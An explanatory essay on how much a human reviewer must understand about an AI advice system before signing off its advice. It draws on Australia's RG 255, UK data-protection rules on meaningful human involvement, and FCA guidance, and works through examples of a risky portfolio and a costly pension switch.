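# What a human reviewer must understand to sign off an AI system's advice without knowing its code

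## The reviewer's task and the 2016 Australian standard

Software now produces advice that people once got only from professionals. An online tool picks an investment portfolio, a program drafts a lawyer's letter, a hospital system suggests a diagnosis, and an insurer's model recommends whether to pay a claim. Some of this is regulated advice, which only licensed or qualified people or firms may legally give. Firms that use such software often have someone check its output, but that person can rarely read the code.

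A reviewer approves, changes or rejects an AI system's advice before or after it reaches the client. Sign-off is the recorded approval by which a reviewer or firm takes responsibility for a piece of advice. In August 2016, Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), partly answered the question of how much a reviewer must understand before signing. In *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients*, which the industry calls Regulatory Guide 255 or RG 255, ASIC wrote that firms need not understand the computer code, but they need people who understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithms. Roughly, the rationale is why the system recommends what it does, the risks are the ways it can be wrong, and the rules are the decision rules and limits it applies.

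### One piece of advice, from questionnaire to client

This example combines two illustrations from ASIC's guide. A client with $7,500 in savings finds an online tool that builds portfolios of exchange-traded funds (investment funds bought and sold like shares). The opening screens list what the tool does not cover, such as paying off debt or keeping a cash reserve. The client accepts those limits and answers questions about finances and goals. The tool should screen out anyone it does not suit. For everyone else, it matches the answers to one of a few ready-made portfolios and generates a Statement of Advice, the document a client must receive with personal advice.

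In an invented example of a fault, the client says the money is for a house deposit in eighteen months but also ticks the box for a high tolerance of losses. The program gives more weight to the second answer and recommends a portfolio made up almost entirely of shares.

A reviewer who opens this file sees the client's answers, the recommendation and the statement. The reviewer can see without knowing the code that eighteen months is a short time to hold shares bought with money already meant for something else, and can reject the advice, change it, or ask the client which answer is right. If the review comes before delivery, the client receives the advice only after the reviewer signs off. If the file is sampled a month later, the client already owns the shares, and the job is then to find the client and repair any loss.

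A bad rule in a program can harm more people than a careless human adviser, because it affects every client whose answers trigger it. A reviewer who finds a fault in one client's advice therefore has to ask whether it is peculiar to that file or comes from the rule behind it. ASIC raised the same problem when it discussed insurance, because an insurer may treat many clients' losses from one flawed algorithm as a single claim, which could leave the firm badly short of cover.

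The firm is responsible when the advice is wrong, even if it bought the tool from someone else. Under Australia's Corporations Act, if no individual gives the advice, the duties to the client fall on the legal person that offers it through a computer program, usually the licensed company or a representative that the company has authorised. The main duty is to act in the client's best interests. *Could digital advice tools place licensees at risk of class action?* (Dew, 2025) quotes Nathan Hodge and Amanda Engels, partners at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, as saying that the licensee "is effectively the adviser in this context". A client who can show a loss from a breach of duty may claim compensation, and the firm may then have a claim against the developer, depending on what went wrong and the terms of their contract. Hodge and Engels knew of a small number of class actions seeking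 damages for breach of the best interests duty, none of them about a digital tool.

A human adviser who takes over from a tool and gives the advice becomes the provider and owes the duties personally. In another of ASIC's examples, a tool turns away a client whose affairs are too complicated, and an adviser goes over the data the client entered, checks it with the client, and gives the advice. An employee who only samples finished files is not the provider. Under the guide, the provider is answerable to the client, whoever did the checking.

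### Three kinds of system

What a reviewer can find out about a system depends a good deal on how it works.

The simplest kind of advice system is a decision tree. Someone writes the rules in advance, for example that a client who needs the money within three years gets no more than a fifth of it in shares. The program follows those rules, so the same answers always lead to the same advice. A reviewer with the rules on paper can trace any recommendation by hand.

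Nobody writes the rules for a statistical model trained on past cases. An insurer might start with many thousands of old claims and their outcomes. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. Given a new claim, the model outputs a number, such as an 80% chance of fraud. Some models have few enough weights for a person to read, but others have far too many. Any model can reproduce mistakes that people made in the old cases.

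A large language model is also a statistical model, but it is trained on a vast body of text and produces prose. Given a client's file, it drafts the advice itself, often fluently and with reasons. It may produce different advice when the same facts are worded differently. The draft may also contain invented facts that sound as convincing as the true ones. *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mallesons, warns of outputs that are "superficially plausible" but false. Australian advice practices were already using AI to help produce statements of advice in 2024, according to Dew's *Advisers warned outsourcing investment decisions AI* (2024).

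RG 255 best suits systems built on decision trees. ASIC asked firms to document "decision trees or decision rules" where relevant, which is easy enough when somebody wrote the rules. It is much less clear what a firm should document as the rules of a language model.

### What RG 255 asks for

ASIC defines digital advice as automated financial product advice that uses algorithms and technology "without the direct involvement of a human adviser". The guide uses "must" for legal obligations and separates them from what ASIC "expects". The sentence about rationale, risks and rules is an expectation. A firm that ignores it has not automatically broken the law, but ASIC warned that it would be more likely to make inquiries in that case. The expectation rests on a general legal obligation to have adequate human and technological resources for the licensed service.

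The guide describes two roles. First, the firm should have at least one person with a general understanding of the technology and algorithms. ASIC did not expect every firm to understand "the specific computer coding", but it expected "people within the business" to understand the rationale, risks and rules. Second, the firm needs at least one person with the skills and experience to review the quality of the advice thoroughly. A suitably qualified person should check a sample of the advice for compliance with the law. ASIC set no sample size, but it wanted frequent reviews at the start and closer scrutiny after any change to an algorithm.

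So the standard applies to the firm. ASIC added in a note that the two roles need not be filled by the same person. A firm can therefore meet the guide with a reviewer who knows advice law but not how the tool works, as long as a colleague understands the tool. The guide doesn't require the two to talk to each other, which seems an odd gap. The colleague may know that the tool handles short time horizons badly, but the reviewer who sees the client with the house deposit may not.

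A longer list of duties concerns the algorithms themselves. ASIC expects a firm to:

- keep design documents that set out each algorithm's purpose, scope and design
- write a test strategy, with test cases and results, and test both before launch and regularly afterwards
- control changes to the algorithm and keep records of them for seven years
- update the algorithm when markets or the law change
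- stop giving advice when it finds an error likely to cause client loss or a breach of the law, and not resume until it has fixed the defect
- run an internal sign-off process to confirm that it has taken all these steps.

The sign-off in that last item covers the controls around the algorithm. No one has to sign each piece of advice, and advice outside the sample may reach a client without a human looking at it. Switching off a faulty algorithm is unlikely to be enough, because ASIC also expects the firm to find the clients who received bad advice and compensate those who lost money.

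The guide is brief about the review itself. It states that reviewers should assess all the information and use their judgement, rather than treat the review as a "tick-a-box" exercise. ASIC offered no way to tell whether they do. The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer shows this bias by approving the shares because the tool is normally right, even though the eighteen-month deadline is on the page.

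A firm can easily collect the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers change or reject, but this figure is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a tool gets 5 cases in every 100 wrong and the reviewer overrides 5. The reviewer may have caught every error, or may have overridden five good recommendations and missed every error.

In 2019 ASIC itself reviewed a sample of advice files from two online tools operating under the licence of Lime FS, a Sydney firm. According to ASIC's *Lime FS Pty Ltd agrees to shut down digital advice tools*, the tools made inadequate inquiries about clients' goals and finances, and some recommendations conflicted with what the client wanted or with other recommendations from the tools. ASIC also doubted that the firm could monitor the advice, and Lime FS closed both tools. A competent person can find such faults in a file without seeing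 any code, which is decent evidence for ASIC's view that a reviewer doesn't need to see it. But other faults are harder to find. A tool that gave slightly worse advice to one group of clients could produce files that each looked fine.

### The critics, and Bahrain's version

Days after the guide was released, its operational standards were called "quite low" by Paul Resnik, co-founder of FinaMetrica, which sold tools for assessing clients' risk tolerance. Resnik told Jassmyn (2016), in *ASIC robo guidance not adequate*, that a robo-advice firm needed only one person who understood the algorithm and one who could review the advice, "and they can even be the same person". He also complained that ASIC had hardly touched on knowing the client or on investment standards. FinaMetrica had a commercial interest in stricter rules on knowing the client.

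Resnik read the text correctly, since a note that the two people need not be the same allows them to be. The text can't settle whether that is the worst arrangement, but I would not call it that, because a reviewer who also knows the algorithm at least knows where to look. The problem is that nobody checks that person's blind spots. Someone who wrongly believes that the tool handles short horizons properly will pass the test results and then pass the files too. ASIC would presumably reply that it tied the number of people to the size and complexity of the business, which leaves a small firm with many online clients in an uncertain position.

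Decimal, which supplied robo-advice platforms, argued that the guide held digital providers to far stricter accountability than traditional advisers (Goh, 2016, *RG 255 potentially blurs lines*). ASIC held that the law is technology neutral and that both have the same duties. Decimal also asked what happens when a traditional adviser automates some seemingly trivial part of the job. That point looks stronger now, because an adviser whose software drafts the whole statement of advice has automated much more than a trivial part.

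Bahrain adopted a firmer version of the sentence in April 2019. Under the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Algorithm Governance* (2019), a firm that gives digital financial advice must "understand and control" the rationale, risks and decision rules behind the algorithm. The rule is binding and appears in a paragraph about outsourcing. A firm may pay someone else to develop and maintain the tool, but it remains responsible for the method and the quality of the advice. The central bank treats understanding and control as necessary for a firm to carry that responsibility.

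Requiring control adds something to requiring understanding, because a firm may understand that a tool it has bought mishandles short horizons and still have to wait for the vendor to fix it. The Central Bank of Bahrain also requires controls that suspend the advice when a client gives conflicting answers to the risk questions. Such controls would probably have stopped the $7,500 recommendation if the firm had treated a near deadline and a high tolerance for losses as conflicting.

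Firms that buy their AI systems may not understand them either. In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, looked at how larger institutions used AI. Mallesons reports that APRA found an "overreliance on vendor presentations and summaries" without enough examination of the main risks.

### The guide in 2026

ASIC wrote RG 255 for advice given with no adviser directly involved, but asked firms that mix digital and human advice to consider it too. The mixed case has since become more important. ifa's *ASIC flags concerns around AI governance risks for licensees* reports that the 23 financial firms whose AI use ASIC reviewed in 2024 used it mainly to support human decisions and improve efficiency. An adviser who works from a machine's draft owes the client an adviser's full duties. RG 255 gives that adviser little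 guidance on what to know about the machine, apart from steps to confirm the client's data and clear up inconsistencies.

ASIC has not rewritten the guide to fill the gap. In September 2026, its web page for *RG 255 Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016) still showed the original issue date of 30 August 2016. The document's history lists minor updates in June 2021 and March 2022 on fees, advisers' training standards and breach reporting. Neither changed the sentence about rationale, risks and rules.

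The Corporations Act also contains no duty specific to AI, as the law firm Hall & Wilcox explains in *How regulation is catching up with AI for AFS licensees*; the general licence duties apply, including to models that a firm buys from others. ASIC's May 2026 letter to the industry was about the cyber threat from advanced AI models, not the review of advice. *ASIC tightens AI watch, speeds up licensing* (Martin, 2026) reports that ASIC promises tougher scrutiny of AI in its corporate plan for 2026–27. ASIC also plans to review how banks use AI and how that affects customers, according to iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*.

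## What laws, regulators and professional bodies require of a reviewer

ASIC asked reviewers to use real judgement but offered no way to tell whether they had. Under European data protection law, the rights of the person affected depend on whether the reviewer used real judgement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from leaving a decision with serious effects on someone entirely to a machine, with a few exceptions. The obvious way round this rule is to employ a person to click "approve" whatever the quality of the output, which is known as token review or rubber-stamping.

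The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, have both issued guidelines on human review of AI recommendations. According to the ICO's 2019 summary of their common position, reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not apply it "routinely". They must weigh it up and interpret it, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

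The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. The new Article 22A took effect on 5 February 2026, as Leiu explains in *Automated decision-making* (2026). It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO as saying that the law on such decisions moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British firm may now let a machine make most decisions alone, provided the firm gives the people affected certain protections.

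The ICO published draft guidance on the new article in March 2026 and took comments until 29 May (ICO, 2026). Edwin Coe expects a final version later in the year (*AI and recruitment*). A code of practice, which the ICO has a legal duty to prepare, will follow. The draft gives the ICO's current opinion of what the law means, and its details may change.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report on human review by LOTI and Shoosmiths, notes that Britain has no general AI statute. The EU has one, the AI Act, which has separate rules on human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk.

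### Which advice the British test covers

Data protection law has rules on automated decision-making (ADM) but does not regulate advice as such. According to the ICO's draft chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the rules apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human is meaningfully involved.

The ICO reads "decision" broadly, as a conclusion that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights, but the system must evaluate something about the person for its output to count. A shop's till that rejects certain payment cards is only applying a decision the shop made in advance. A lettings platform makes a decision about someone when it studies their rental history, payments and behaviour to judge whether they may rent an expensive flat.

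This distinction matters for the simplest advice tools. A robo-adviser built on a decision tree falls somewhere between the ICO's two examples. It resembles the till because a person wrote its rules, but it also evaluates clients when it sorts them by age, savings and tolerance for losses, and the person who wrote the rules never saw the client. Statistical models and language models much more clearly resemble the lettings platform.

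Whether an effect is significant depends on the person as well as the decision. The ICO's examples include effects on creditworthiness, access to a bank account, the provision or denial of insurance, and access to medical treatment. An insurer's refusal to pay a claim plainly qualifies. The portfolio recommended to the client with the house deposit is a harder case, because the client can still say no. But the ICO also lists effects on a person's financial circumstances and choices, so a firm would be unwise to assume that a recommendation is exempt merely because the client can reject it. If a firm can't confidently separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who won't, the ICO wants it to protect them all.

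A program that drafts a lawyer's letter will often fall outside the test, because a letter doesn't have to decide anything about a person. The lawyer's duties when signing it must then come from another source.

### What the reviewer must know

The draft chapter gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, consider the relevant data, and be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks".

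That last phrase is close to ASIC's "rationale, risks and rules", and neither regulator asks the reviewer to read code. The ICO goes a little further and does not count the people who design or build a system as being involved in its decisions, because they finish their work long before anyone submits an application. A claims handler who can't program may therefore contribute more human involvement than a programmer who knows every line of the code but never sees the file.

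The Australian guide lets a firm divide the knowledge between two people, but the ICO expects the person who takes part in the decision to have it. A reviewer who relies on a colleague to know the tool would probably fail the ICO's test.

Slaughter and May, a law firm, noted that the draft puts more weight on the reviewer's capacity than earlier guidance did. The 2019 guidance used the word "competence", which a firm could define largely as it liked. The draft's wording, "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks", at least gives trainers four topics to cover.

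It is much less clear what a reviewer would have to know under the heading "logic". For a decision tree, it is the written rules. For a statistical model, it might be which facts carry most weight and in which direction they push the result. For a language model, it is hard to say what the answer would be. The ICO has acknowledged part of this difficulty, writing in earlier material on its AI auditing work that errors in machine-learning systems may not be easy for a human reviewer "to identify, understand or fix". In the 2026 draft, it similarly warns that profiling, the automated analysis of a person's behaviour or characteristics, is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result fully. The ICO's remedy is to "critically assess" any profiling the firm uses.

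It seems to follow that some systems are too opaque for anyone to review in the legal sense, and that a firm using one should treat its decisions as automated. The ICO does not draw that conclusion. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), a commentary on the law blog Data Protection Report, predicted that interpretability would remain a challenge even with guidance on what "meaningful" requires. Seven years later, the draft has not really solved the problem.

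Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own data protection rules, gives a more practical list in a brochure on AI. It recommends training reviewers to spot when a system could mislead them and to explain why. Reviewers should also know how often the system might be wrong and how their own expertise complements it.

The error rate is probably the most useful item there, and a reviewer can use it without seeing any code. Suppose an insurer's model flags claims as fraudulent, and past investigations have cleared one flagged claimant in five. A handler who knows this will expect that a flagged claimant may well be honest. If the handler also knows that most of the mistakes involve people who have recently moved house, they can check for that first. A handler who has taken a general course on machine learning may know neither fact, though a certificate from the course would be easier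 for the firm to produce.

The draft chapter sets no test of competence, such as an examination, a pass mark or a minimum share of errors that a reviewer should catch. A firm can therefore conclude that its reviewers are "suitably trained" without finding out whether they notice bad advice.

### What the reviewer must see and be free to do

The table sets the ICO's 2019 position beside its 2026 draft on four points. The last column gives a question that neither settles.

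| | ICO, 2019 | ICO draft, 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Competence to go against the recommendation | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to test competence |
| Information | The reviewer weighs up and interprets the recommendation | The reviewer takes into account the data and factors behind the decision | Whether some evidence must come from outside the system |
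| Authority | Power to override, with no penalty for using it | Discretion and power to change the outcome before it takes effect | How much time a review needs |
| Record | Monitoring reports that flag routine agreement | A record of how the person was involved | What would prove that the reviewer considered the case |

Two of the ICO's worked examples show that meaningful involvement depends heavily on the information the reviewer has. In the first, an attendance system flags an employee who has clocked in late a certain number of times. A human resources manager looks at the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement.

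The second example, from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, also passes. A recruitment tool ranks candidates on their answers to interview questions. A recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, and can also consult other material, such as CVs, before deciding whom to take forward.

The recruiter is in a better position than the manager because a CV is evidence the tool did not produce. If the clock is wrong, the attendance data are wrong in the same way, and a manager who reads them carefully will still confirm the mistake. The ICO does not mention this difference, but it matters a good deal for regulated advice. A reviewer who sees only a language model's summary of a client's file can check the advice against the summary, but not whether the summary matches the file.

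A reviewer must use the relevant material, not just have access to it. The ICO describes a hiring manager who can see each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review them all, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the decisions on the red candidates solely automated. The same manager may have properly reviewed the greens, but the test applies to each decision, so a firm can't describe its process as a whole as "human-reviewed".

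The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because a person whose file nobody opened had no human involved in their decision, however careful the reviewer was with other files. ASIC, the Australian regulator, accepts sampling because it wants to know whether the tool works, whereas the ICO wants to know whether a human took part in each person's decision. A firm could therefore follow ASIC's guide perfectly and still run a service that the ICO considers fully automated.

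The reviewer therefore also has to act before the firm applies the decision to the person, while the outcome can still change. A reviewer who finds the house-deposit error a month later may get the client's money back, but the original advice would still not count as a human decision.

The texts agree most closely that a reviewer must have the authority to reject the system's advice. The ICO's 2019 blog post added that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. This matters because a firm can easily grant formal authority and still discourage reviewers from using it. A handler may have the right to reject the model's output, but have a manager who responds to each rejection by asking why the queue is running late.

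The draft sets no minimum time for a review. A claims handler who gets 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. That might be enough for a cracked phone screen. For a disputed disability claim with forty pages of medical notes, it would leave all five of the ICO's criteria unmet in practice, even if the handler is well trained and has full authority. The criteria also don't require a firm to work out how long a careful reading takes and compare that with the time it allows. A firm could do this even if cases arguably vary too much for a regulator to set a minimum.

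### What the firm must record

The draft directs firms to keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision, but does not specify what form the record should take. A log showing that a particular employee pressed an approval button at 10:42 is weak evidence that the employee thought about the decision.

In 2019 the ICO suggested that firms should monitor their reviewers and flag cases where people routinely agree with the system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. Such decisions may count as solely automated. Evidence of real assessment is needed to make this approach workable, because a high rate of agreement, like an override rate, proves little alone.

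ADGM's brochure similarly advises firms to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the output, find out why, and flag routine agreement. It also calls for reviewers to give a meaningful explanation when they reject an output. This is sensible because the firm can learn from the reasons. But if a firm demands written reasons only for rejections, approval becomes the quicker option for a tired reviewer. Asking for a line of reasoning either way would remove that difference, and ADGM's advice to find out why reviewers accept outputs lends some support to this.

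### When the review fails the test

If a British firm fails the test, its decisions count as automated. That is not necessarily unlawful, but the firm must give the people affected information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention, and let them contest the result. In its material for employers, the ICO presents a choice between putting a real reviewer into every decision and letting the system decide with these safeguards in place.

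A firm can therefore lawfully abandon an unworkable review. This may be more honest for a company that makes thousands of small decisions a day, since a person who approves every file without checking it gives the client false comfort. But it could also remove reviewers who were doing some good.

Dropping the reviewer doesn't remove the need for someone to understand the system. Slaughter and May point out that general statements about the technology in a privacy notice don't satisfy the first safeguard, which requires the firm using the system to explain the actual outcome and the aspects of the person's case that influenced it. LOTI and Shoosmiths think the duty to explain a decision's logic and consequences clearly may itself hold back adoption. An insurer, for example, would need to tell a claimant which facts led the model to refuse the claim, and an insurer that can do that has most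 of what a reviewer would have needed.

The human who intervenes only when someone contests a decision also has a harder job than one who reviews every file, because contested decisions are more likely to be wrong. The ICO's earlier material gives one reason to expect many valid challenges to machine-learning systems: some people are outliers, whose circumstances differ greatly from those in the training data. The training data includes few cases like theirs, so the model is more likely to make mistakes on them. A reviewer who trusts the system because its average accuracy is excellent will therefore trust it too much in the cases that reach the complaints desk.

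The choice is narrower for special category data, which includes health information. A firm may base a fully automated decision on such data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision meets a condition of substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A life insurer that prices policies from medical histories therefore can't simply switch to the automated route if its human review turns out to be token. If none of these exceptions applies, whether its pricing is lawful depends on the quality of the review.

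Firms also have a reason to overstate the human part, because a process that counts as "decision support" escapes these rules. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's costs and benefits, acknowledges that many organisations label their systems that way. It cites a 2024 Bank of England report in which 55% of AI applications at UK financial firms involved automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. Under Article 22A, a decision is automated when no human is meaningfully involved, so the firms must have been using a looser definition. The ICO assessment takes the low rate of automated decision-making among businesses in general as a sign that many systems "retain a level of human involvement", but the "decision support" label doesn't show whether that involvement is meaningful.

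### Financial regulation and the responsible manager

Britain's financial regulators focus on the people who run the firm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, has declined to write rules specific to AI and relies on two existing regimes. The Consumer Duty requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally answerable for parts of the business. The Prudential Regulation Authority has also issued a supervisory statement, SS1/23, on how banks, building societies and the largest investment firms should manage the risk from models. It has been in force since May 2024, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as an expectation "with enforcement bite".

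None of these was designed for someone checking a machine's advice. In early 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. Covington's *UK financial services regulators' approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026) reports that the committee particularly wanted clarity on senior managers' accountability. The FCA raised the same concern that January, when it launched a long-term review of AI in retail finance and asked how the regime would work once AI systems perform functions that humans used to oversee directly.

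That project, the Mills Review, reported in the summer. According to Freshfields (2026), its central idea is that retail finance is moving from assistance to delegation, and that customers and firms will increasingly hand whole tasks to AI. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* sets out the Review's "autonomy spectrum" of human roles. At one end, the human is an operator who uses AI as a tool. The next role is a collaborator, who plans and acts with the AI, followed by a consultant role, in which the AI compares options and recommends one. Along the spectrum, people move from doing tasks to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes.

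A reviewer who signs off individual pieces of advice has roughly the consultant role. At the far end of the spectrum, there may be no individual advice to sign off. For example, an AI agent might move a customer's savings between accounts every week, within limits the customer agreed to, and a person might look at these small decisions once a quarter.

This fits badly with the ICO's draft. Setting a system's boundaries in advance looks a lot like designing it, which the ICO does not count as human involvement, and overseeing outcomes afterwards comes too late to count. So if a person only sets limits and watches results, significant decisions would usually still be solely automated under data protection law. The law now allows such decisions with safeguards, but a firm could truthfully tell the FCA that a human oversees its agent and also have to tell the customer that no human was involved.

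The law firm HSF Kramer notes in its summary of the Mills Review that mismatches with the regulatory framework could emerge as AI in finance becomes more autonomous. But the Review calls the UK framework a "credible foundation" and does not propose replacing the existing regimes. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules will stay as they are, although the firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

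For language models, the FCA already had some evidence that a human check might not be enough. It ran two pilot projects on generative AI for consumers and published a research note in May 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025), the models were promising at simplifying complex information, but validating their outputs took both human judgement and automated tools. The data protection texts differ somewhat, in that they have the reviewer check the file more or less alone. A program that compares every figure in a drafted statement of advice with the client's records would spare the reviewer a task that people do badly when bored.

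### The FCA's examples and the complaint about them

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published the promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision, talks with industry and its own testing schemes. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), says the guidance covers three subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the FCA's examples and to have evidence ready.

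The FCA sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). Australia's prudential regulator found the same weakness a year earlier. A reviewer who learns about a system only from the company that sells it will tend to learn its strengths first.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects, and argued that AI exposes a gap in the accountability of senior managers. The Treasury Committee had specifically asked the FCA to clarify accountability, among other things, so the complaint reflects more than lawyers' general preference for firmer rules than regulators like to give. Rundle's firm does, however, sell advice on such questions.

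Suppose an executive is responsible for an advice business in which forty reviewers check an AI system's drafts. If the reviewers approve everything, the executive needs to know whether training them and tracking their override rate each month would count as reasonable oversight, or whether the firm should have tested which errors they catch. Examples of good practice can help, but they don't set a minimum standard, so an executive whose firm does something different can't tell from them whether its oversight is good enough.

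Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms. In late November the regulator added a statement on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), with expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Firms must communicate transparently with customers, according to *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

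## What it means to know a system's rationale, risks and rules

ASIC's phrase "rationale, risks and rules" doesn't specify what a person who understands a system should be able to say about it, and neither does the ICO's similar wording. Both are easier to use when turned into questions, which a reviewer can either answer or not. An example containing a mistake helps show which questions are worth asking.

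### A pension switch that loses money

In a hypothetical case, a client has $200,000 in a pension fund that charges 1.1% a year. An online tool compares it with a fund that charges 0.7% and advises the client to move the money. According to the statement of advice, annual fees will fall from $2,200 to $1,400, a saving of $800.

The old fund's fee also pays for life and disability insurance, which ends when the client leaves. A similar policy bought separately costs $1,400 a year, so the client would save $800 in fees but end up $600 a year worse off.

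One reviewer checks the arithmetic, finds that both fees and the subtraction are correct, and signs. The reviewer may have been careful, perhaps even rebuilding the calculation in a spreadsheet, but every figure on the page was already correct.

Another reviewer has read a one-page summary of the tool and knows that it advises a switch whenever annual fees would fall by more than $500, and that its questionnaire has no question about insurance. The reviewer therefore knows that a recommendation to switch is based on lower fees and doesn't account for any insurance the client would lose. Without seeing any code, the reviewer looks up the old fund's insurance, gets a price for replacing it, and rejects the advice.

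The reviewer needed to know about both the $500 rule and the gap in the questionnaire. Someone who knew only the rule could easily assume that the tool had already subtracted the cost of new insurance, while someone who knew only about the gap might think the tool's advice to switch was based on something more important than fees.

Knowing the rule also helps the firm find other clients with the same problem. When the two funds' fees differ by 0.4 percentage points, the fee saving passes $500 once the balance is above $125,000, but doesn't cover a $1,400 insurance bill until the balance reaches $350,000. A client with the same funds and a balance between those two figures would lose money by following the advice if they wanted to keep the same cover at the same price. If the firm counted the insurance as a cost and still wanted a gain of more than $500, fees would have to fall by more than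 $1,900.

### The questions and where the answers are

The table lists questions about a system's rationale, risks and rules, with the document or test where a reviewer would look for each answer. The "trained model" column covers statistical models other than language models.

| | Question | Decision tree | Trained model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | What is the tool for, and for which clients? | Design document | Vendor's documentation | The firm's own design document and its instructions to the model |
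| | Which facts does it use, and which does it ignore? | Questionnaire and written rules | List of inputs | No complete answer; the reviewer can see only what the firm supplied |
| | How much does each fact count? | Written rules | The weights, if there are few; otherwise tests that change one fact | Tests only, and the wording may affect the result |
| Risks | How often is it wrong? | Test cases with known right answers | Error rate on past cases kept out of the training | Expert grading of a sample of the firm's own drafts |
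| | Which clients does it serve badly? | Cases with facts the questionnaire omits | Error rates for each group | Graded samples for each group, if the firm can guess the right groups |
| | What is out of date? | Date of the last change to the rules | Dates of the training cases | End date of the training text, and the date of each document supplied |
| | Can it invent facts? | No, but someone may have entered a wrong figure | No, but an input may be wrong | Yes; the reviewer has to check the draft against the file |
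| Rules | What triggers a recommendation? | Written threshold | The cut-off score the firm chose | Often nothing fixed, unless the firm adds a rule in ordinary software |
| | Whom does it turn away? | Screening questions | Screening questions before the model runs | Screening questions, or an instruction that the firm has to test |
| | Which products can it recommend, and who gains? | Product list, with records of ownership and payments | The same records | The same records, if the firm confines the model to the list |
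| | When does a case go to a person? | Written rule | A band of uncertain scores | A separate program, or an instruction that the firm has to test |

The design documents, test results and change records that ASIC expects firms to keep would cover most of what a reviewer needs for a decision tree, but they probably wouldn't reveal a conflict of interest. Suppose the pension tool compares the client's fund with three others, all owned by the firm's parent company. Every comparison could be accurate and every test could pass, because the problem is the choice of funds. A reviewer would also have to see who owns the products and who pays the firm for selling them.

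### From a decision tree to a language model

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a paper that focuses on military uses, distinguishes three kinds of opaque system: those that are opaque to people without technical training, those with too many connections for anyone to inspect, and those that nobody, including the developers, can understand even in principle. Hiring a programmer helps only with the first kind.

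A decision tree is usually hard to understand only for people who can't read code, and a plain-English rule sheet solves that. The pension tool's sheet would need three inputs (the balance and the two fees) and one threshold. With that sheet, a reviewer can answer every question about rationale and rules, and can work out many of the risks by looking for facts the sheet leaves out.

Suppose the firm replaces the tree with a model trained on five years of pension switches that human advisers had labelled suitable or unsuitable. The model gives this client's switch an 86% chance of being suitable, and the firm recommends anything above 70%. The reviewer can't read a $500 rule, because nobody wrote one, but can still get the list of inputs, the cut-off and the error rate. With three inputs, the reviewer might be able to see how much the fee saving affected the result, but with three hundred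 they would have to rely on tests.

The list of inputs can also mislead, because one input may stand in for another that is missing. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), Weld and Bansal describe a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. Any doctor would expect the reverse. Caruana and colleagues, who built the model, concluded that asthma patients typically got prompt and aggressive treatment for lung problems. The model had no input for this treatment. It was highly accurate on the test cases, but would probably have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not been treated this way.

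A pension model could go wrong in a similar way. If most past clients in certain jobs had insurance through their funds, the model might partly rely on occupation as a stand-in for insurance. It would then do well on average but badly for clients whose cover was unusual for their job. An overall error rate would not reveal this, so the reviewer also needs to know which clients the model serves badly.

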